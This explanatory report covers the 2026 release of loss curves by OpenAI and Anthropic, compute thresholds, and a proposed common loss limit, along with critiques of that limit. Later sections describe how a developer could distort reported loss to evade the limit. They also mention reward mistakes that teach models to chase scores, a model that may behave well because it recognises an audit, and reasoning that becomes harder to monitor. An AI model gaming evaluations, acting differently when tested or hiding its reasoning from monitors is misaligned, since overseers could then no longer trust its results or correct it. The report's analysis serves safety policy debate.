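Growth in OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index did not speed up to match the improvement in its loss. If pretraining had improved seven times as fast and everything else had stayed the same, the scores should have risen noticeably faster, so none of the explanations above is complete.

METR offered a possible answer on 5 December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most benchmarks let it write a long chain of reasoning first. A new base model could therefore be much better at single predictions but improve less on benchmarks, if it gained less from long reasoning than the old model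 did. METR published this as a hypothesis, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

A second possibility is that the index lags behind improvements in loss. Developers choose where to apply reinforcement learning, and a new base model may need months of it before it outscores an older one that has had more. In Anthropic's figures, for example, its unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower on AECI. It may have had less training after pretraining.

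A rival trying to plan still faces the old problem of predicting a model's abilities from its loss. In a reply to OpenAI's chart, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI has now shown that a loss of 0.761 on its code corresponded to a score of 176, but judging by o1 and GPT-4o, models with the same loss could score 15 points apart.

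### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

On the day Anthropic released its curve, its co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. This information was at least as useful to competitors as the curve. McCandlish and Kaplan were lead authors of OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper.

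That figure is far below the usual projections. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a run that finished in 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year. Even counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that rate gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead on Epoch AI's index. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would have used less than a fortieth of that and less than five times GPT-4's compute.

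Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability to rapid progress in algorithms, and says total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's strength than its loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no restriction on its research. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, in his view, but companies use it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

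By a rough calculation, extra compute explains only part of the improvement. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a later model at the 10²⁶ limit would have had about six times as much. By the 2020 exponent, six times the compute lowers a loss of 0.295 to about 0.27. Fable 5.2 reached 0.237, which by the same exponent needs about 80 times the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus. If Fable 5.2 was within the limit, Anthropic's methods and data must have raised effective compute at least 13-fold in 33 months, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of threefold annual progress. The calculation is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus from its test scores, and because McCandlish's statement about the limit covered only "most" models, so the largest may be exceptions.

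The published scaling laws still hold after these loss curves, but they are less useful for predicting a rival's models. A developer can still forecast its own next run by training a series of small models of increasing size with its current methods. An outsider who knew the same exponent and had an accurate count of Anthropic's chips would have greatly overestimated the compute behind its 2026 models or greatly underestimated their ability. No published law covers the most important part of the forecast, which is how far a company's private methods have shifted its curve.

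Anthropic had a policy interest in the disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for their frontier-model rules at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic has been asking for 10²⁵ since June 2026. Its own models are evidence that the higher threshold misses some of the world's strongest systems, and McCandlish's statement supports that argument. Anthropic's policy interest doesn't make the statement less credible, since a company that wanted to impress investors or feared tighter rules would have had reasons to keep quiet.

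### What competitors learned

Pachocki had judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the help to competitors, and the harm to OpenAI looks moderate. Competitors learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model 0.029 better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about two months of progress at the recent rate. They also got strong evidence that pretraining is still worth the investment, after two years of rumours that it had stalled. They did not get the training recipe, compute figures or data mixture.

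In that respect, the charts served the purpose that the 2020 and 2022 papers once served. An executive at a smaller company deciding whether to fund a large pretraining run can now point to the records of two leading developers. Anthropic's statement about compute also suggests that such a company may be held back more by its methods and data than by the size of its largest run.

If the releases become regular and other companies join in, rivals could tell whether they were falling behind in pretraining months before a competitor's model reached the market. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to publish, arguing that the first figures needn't be comparable across companies because the trend across each company's own models matters most. Anthropic published four days later.

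### A common limit on loss

Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan summarises it, each developer would adopt "common limits" that depend on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. Each would commit individually, so no treaty or regulator would be necessary. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the whole field would agree on limits. He linked it to the White House Accord, under which the companies had already agreed to develop safety standards.

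Loss has several advantages for this purpose. It reduces a broad range of abilities to one number and, unlike a benchmark, has no maximum score for models to reach. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which Pachocki thinks some of the risks arise, and it may give early warning of untested abilities. Compute has none of these advantages, and as Anthropic's models show, a developer can make a great deal of progress without using much more of it.

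Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers should keep tracking it as an early warning. He objects to making it the limit, first because it does not account for reinforcement learning. Suppose the companies had agreed on a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale. GPT-4.5, at 0.876, would have broken it, while o3, at 0.902, would have stayed within it despite scoring 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, nearly a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Scores also rose 10.5 points across Anthropic's three Sonnet models without any change in loss.

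This objection is decisive against a limit on loss alone. It has less force against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements. It is harder for Pachocki to explain why developers should still measure loss if they had to measure the finished model's abilities anyway. Measuring loss would probably give them more time, since a developer knows the loss of a base model months before it can test the product.

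Kaplan next argues that a developer could easily publish a loss that makes its model look worse than it is. It might change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, train the model to generate text by a method that doesn't minimise next-token loss, or test it on text in a format it had seldom seen. These changes need not weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. By contrast, a developer that wanted to look weak on a capabilities index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

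Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a token that does appear. A much smaller distortion would be enough to hide the whole gap of 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model. The developer would need to raise the loss by 29 on one token in a thousand. It could pick tokens that rarely matter to users, such as unusual symbols, and restore the model's ability to predict them in later training. An auditor with access to the model would probably notice something that crude, but would find it much harder to object to a learning-rate schedule that the developer could defend as a research choice.

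Kaplan seems to take the objection about incentives most seriously. If developers are barred from improving pretraining beyond some point, they will turn to small, cheap base models and very heavy reinforcement learning, and might even move next-token training into that later stage to escape the limit. He thinks that would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a reward mistake in even one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in ways that further optimisation strengthens.

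His evidence comes from four Claude models that went through the same later training. An automated audit scored each model for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better.

| Model, smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which fits Kaplan's view that a more intelligent base model generalises better from alignment training. But these are four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. A model may behave well because it recognises an audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

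As loss falls, models can also complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which removes one of the main ways to monitor them. OpenAI reports this pattern across its models, along with some decline in how readable GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is. Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan acknowledges these problems but argues that the models used as monitors will improve along with pretraining. Published work has not settled whether they improve as fast as the models they monitor, and most of the disagreement between the two companies is about this question.

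### How much a limit would slow rivals

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. The study covered 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov adjusted each base model's loss to remove the effect of its tokenizer, then fitted a linear regression predicting the Epoch score from that loss and the model's release date. The regression explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores. For models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 a year for the best open models overall.

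Holding loss fixed would therefore cut progress to about 52 per cent of its earlier rate, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov treats a halving as the most that a limit could achieve, and doubts that the result carries over to closed models. Developers under a limit would move people and chips into the improvements still open to them, so scores at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than they did when nobody had a reason to concentrate on those improvements. On the other hand, reinforcement learning was still producing its easy gains during those 18 months, and they may not be repeated.

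A limit would affect rivals unequally. A developer at the limit would progress at the slower rate, while one still below it could keep improving its pretraining. Open models trailed closed ones by about eight points in early 2026. If the leaders gained 6.9 points a year and the followers 13.3, the followers would close that gap in about 15 months. Leaders would then have to accept losing their advantage under the agreement, and they might want the limit to bind only once followers had signed up too.

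A common limit also requires a common measure. OpenAI's 0.761 has no known equivalent on Anthropic's scale, and the only way to find one is to test both companies' base models on the same text. Ivanov's adjustment for tokenizers shows that this is possible for open models. For closed models, an outsider would need access to base models that the companies never release. The test text would also have to stay secret, or developers would end up training on it.

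Kaplan would rather have developers track a combination of loss, the finished model's score on an index such as Epoch AI's, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research with people still overseeing the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with roughly an employee's access and could test models before release. Amodei has also suggested that a company wait for a period after training a new internal model before using it for research on the next one.

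Anthropic has already begun slowing down on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and spend the time on alignment research and on protecting its models from theft. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points, well within the margin of error on a single model's score. Rivals therefore could not tell from public benchmarks whether Anthropic had kept its promise, though an evaluator inside the company could.
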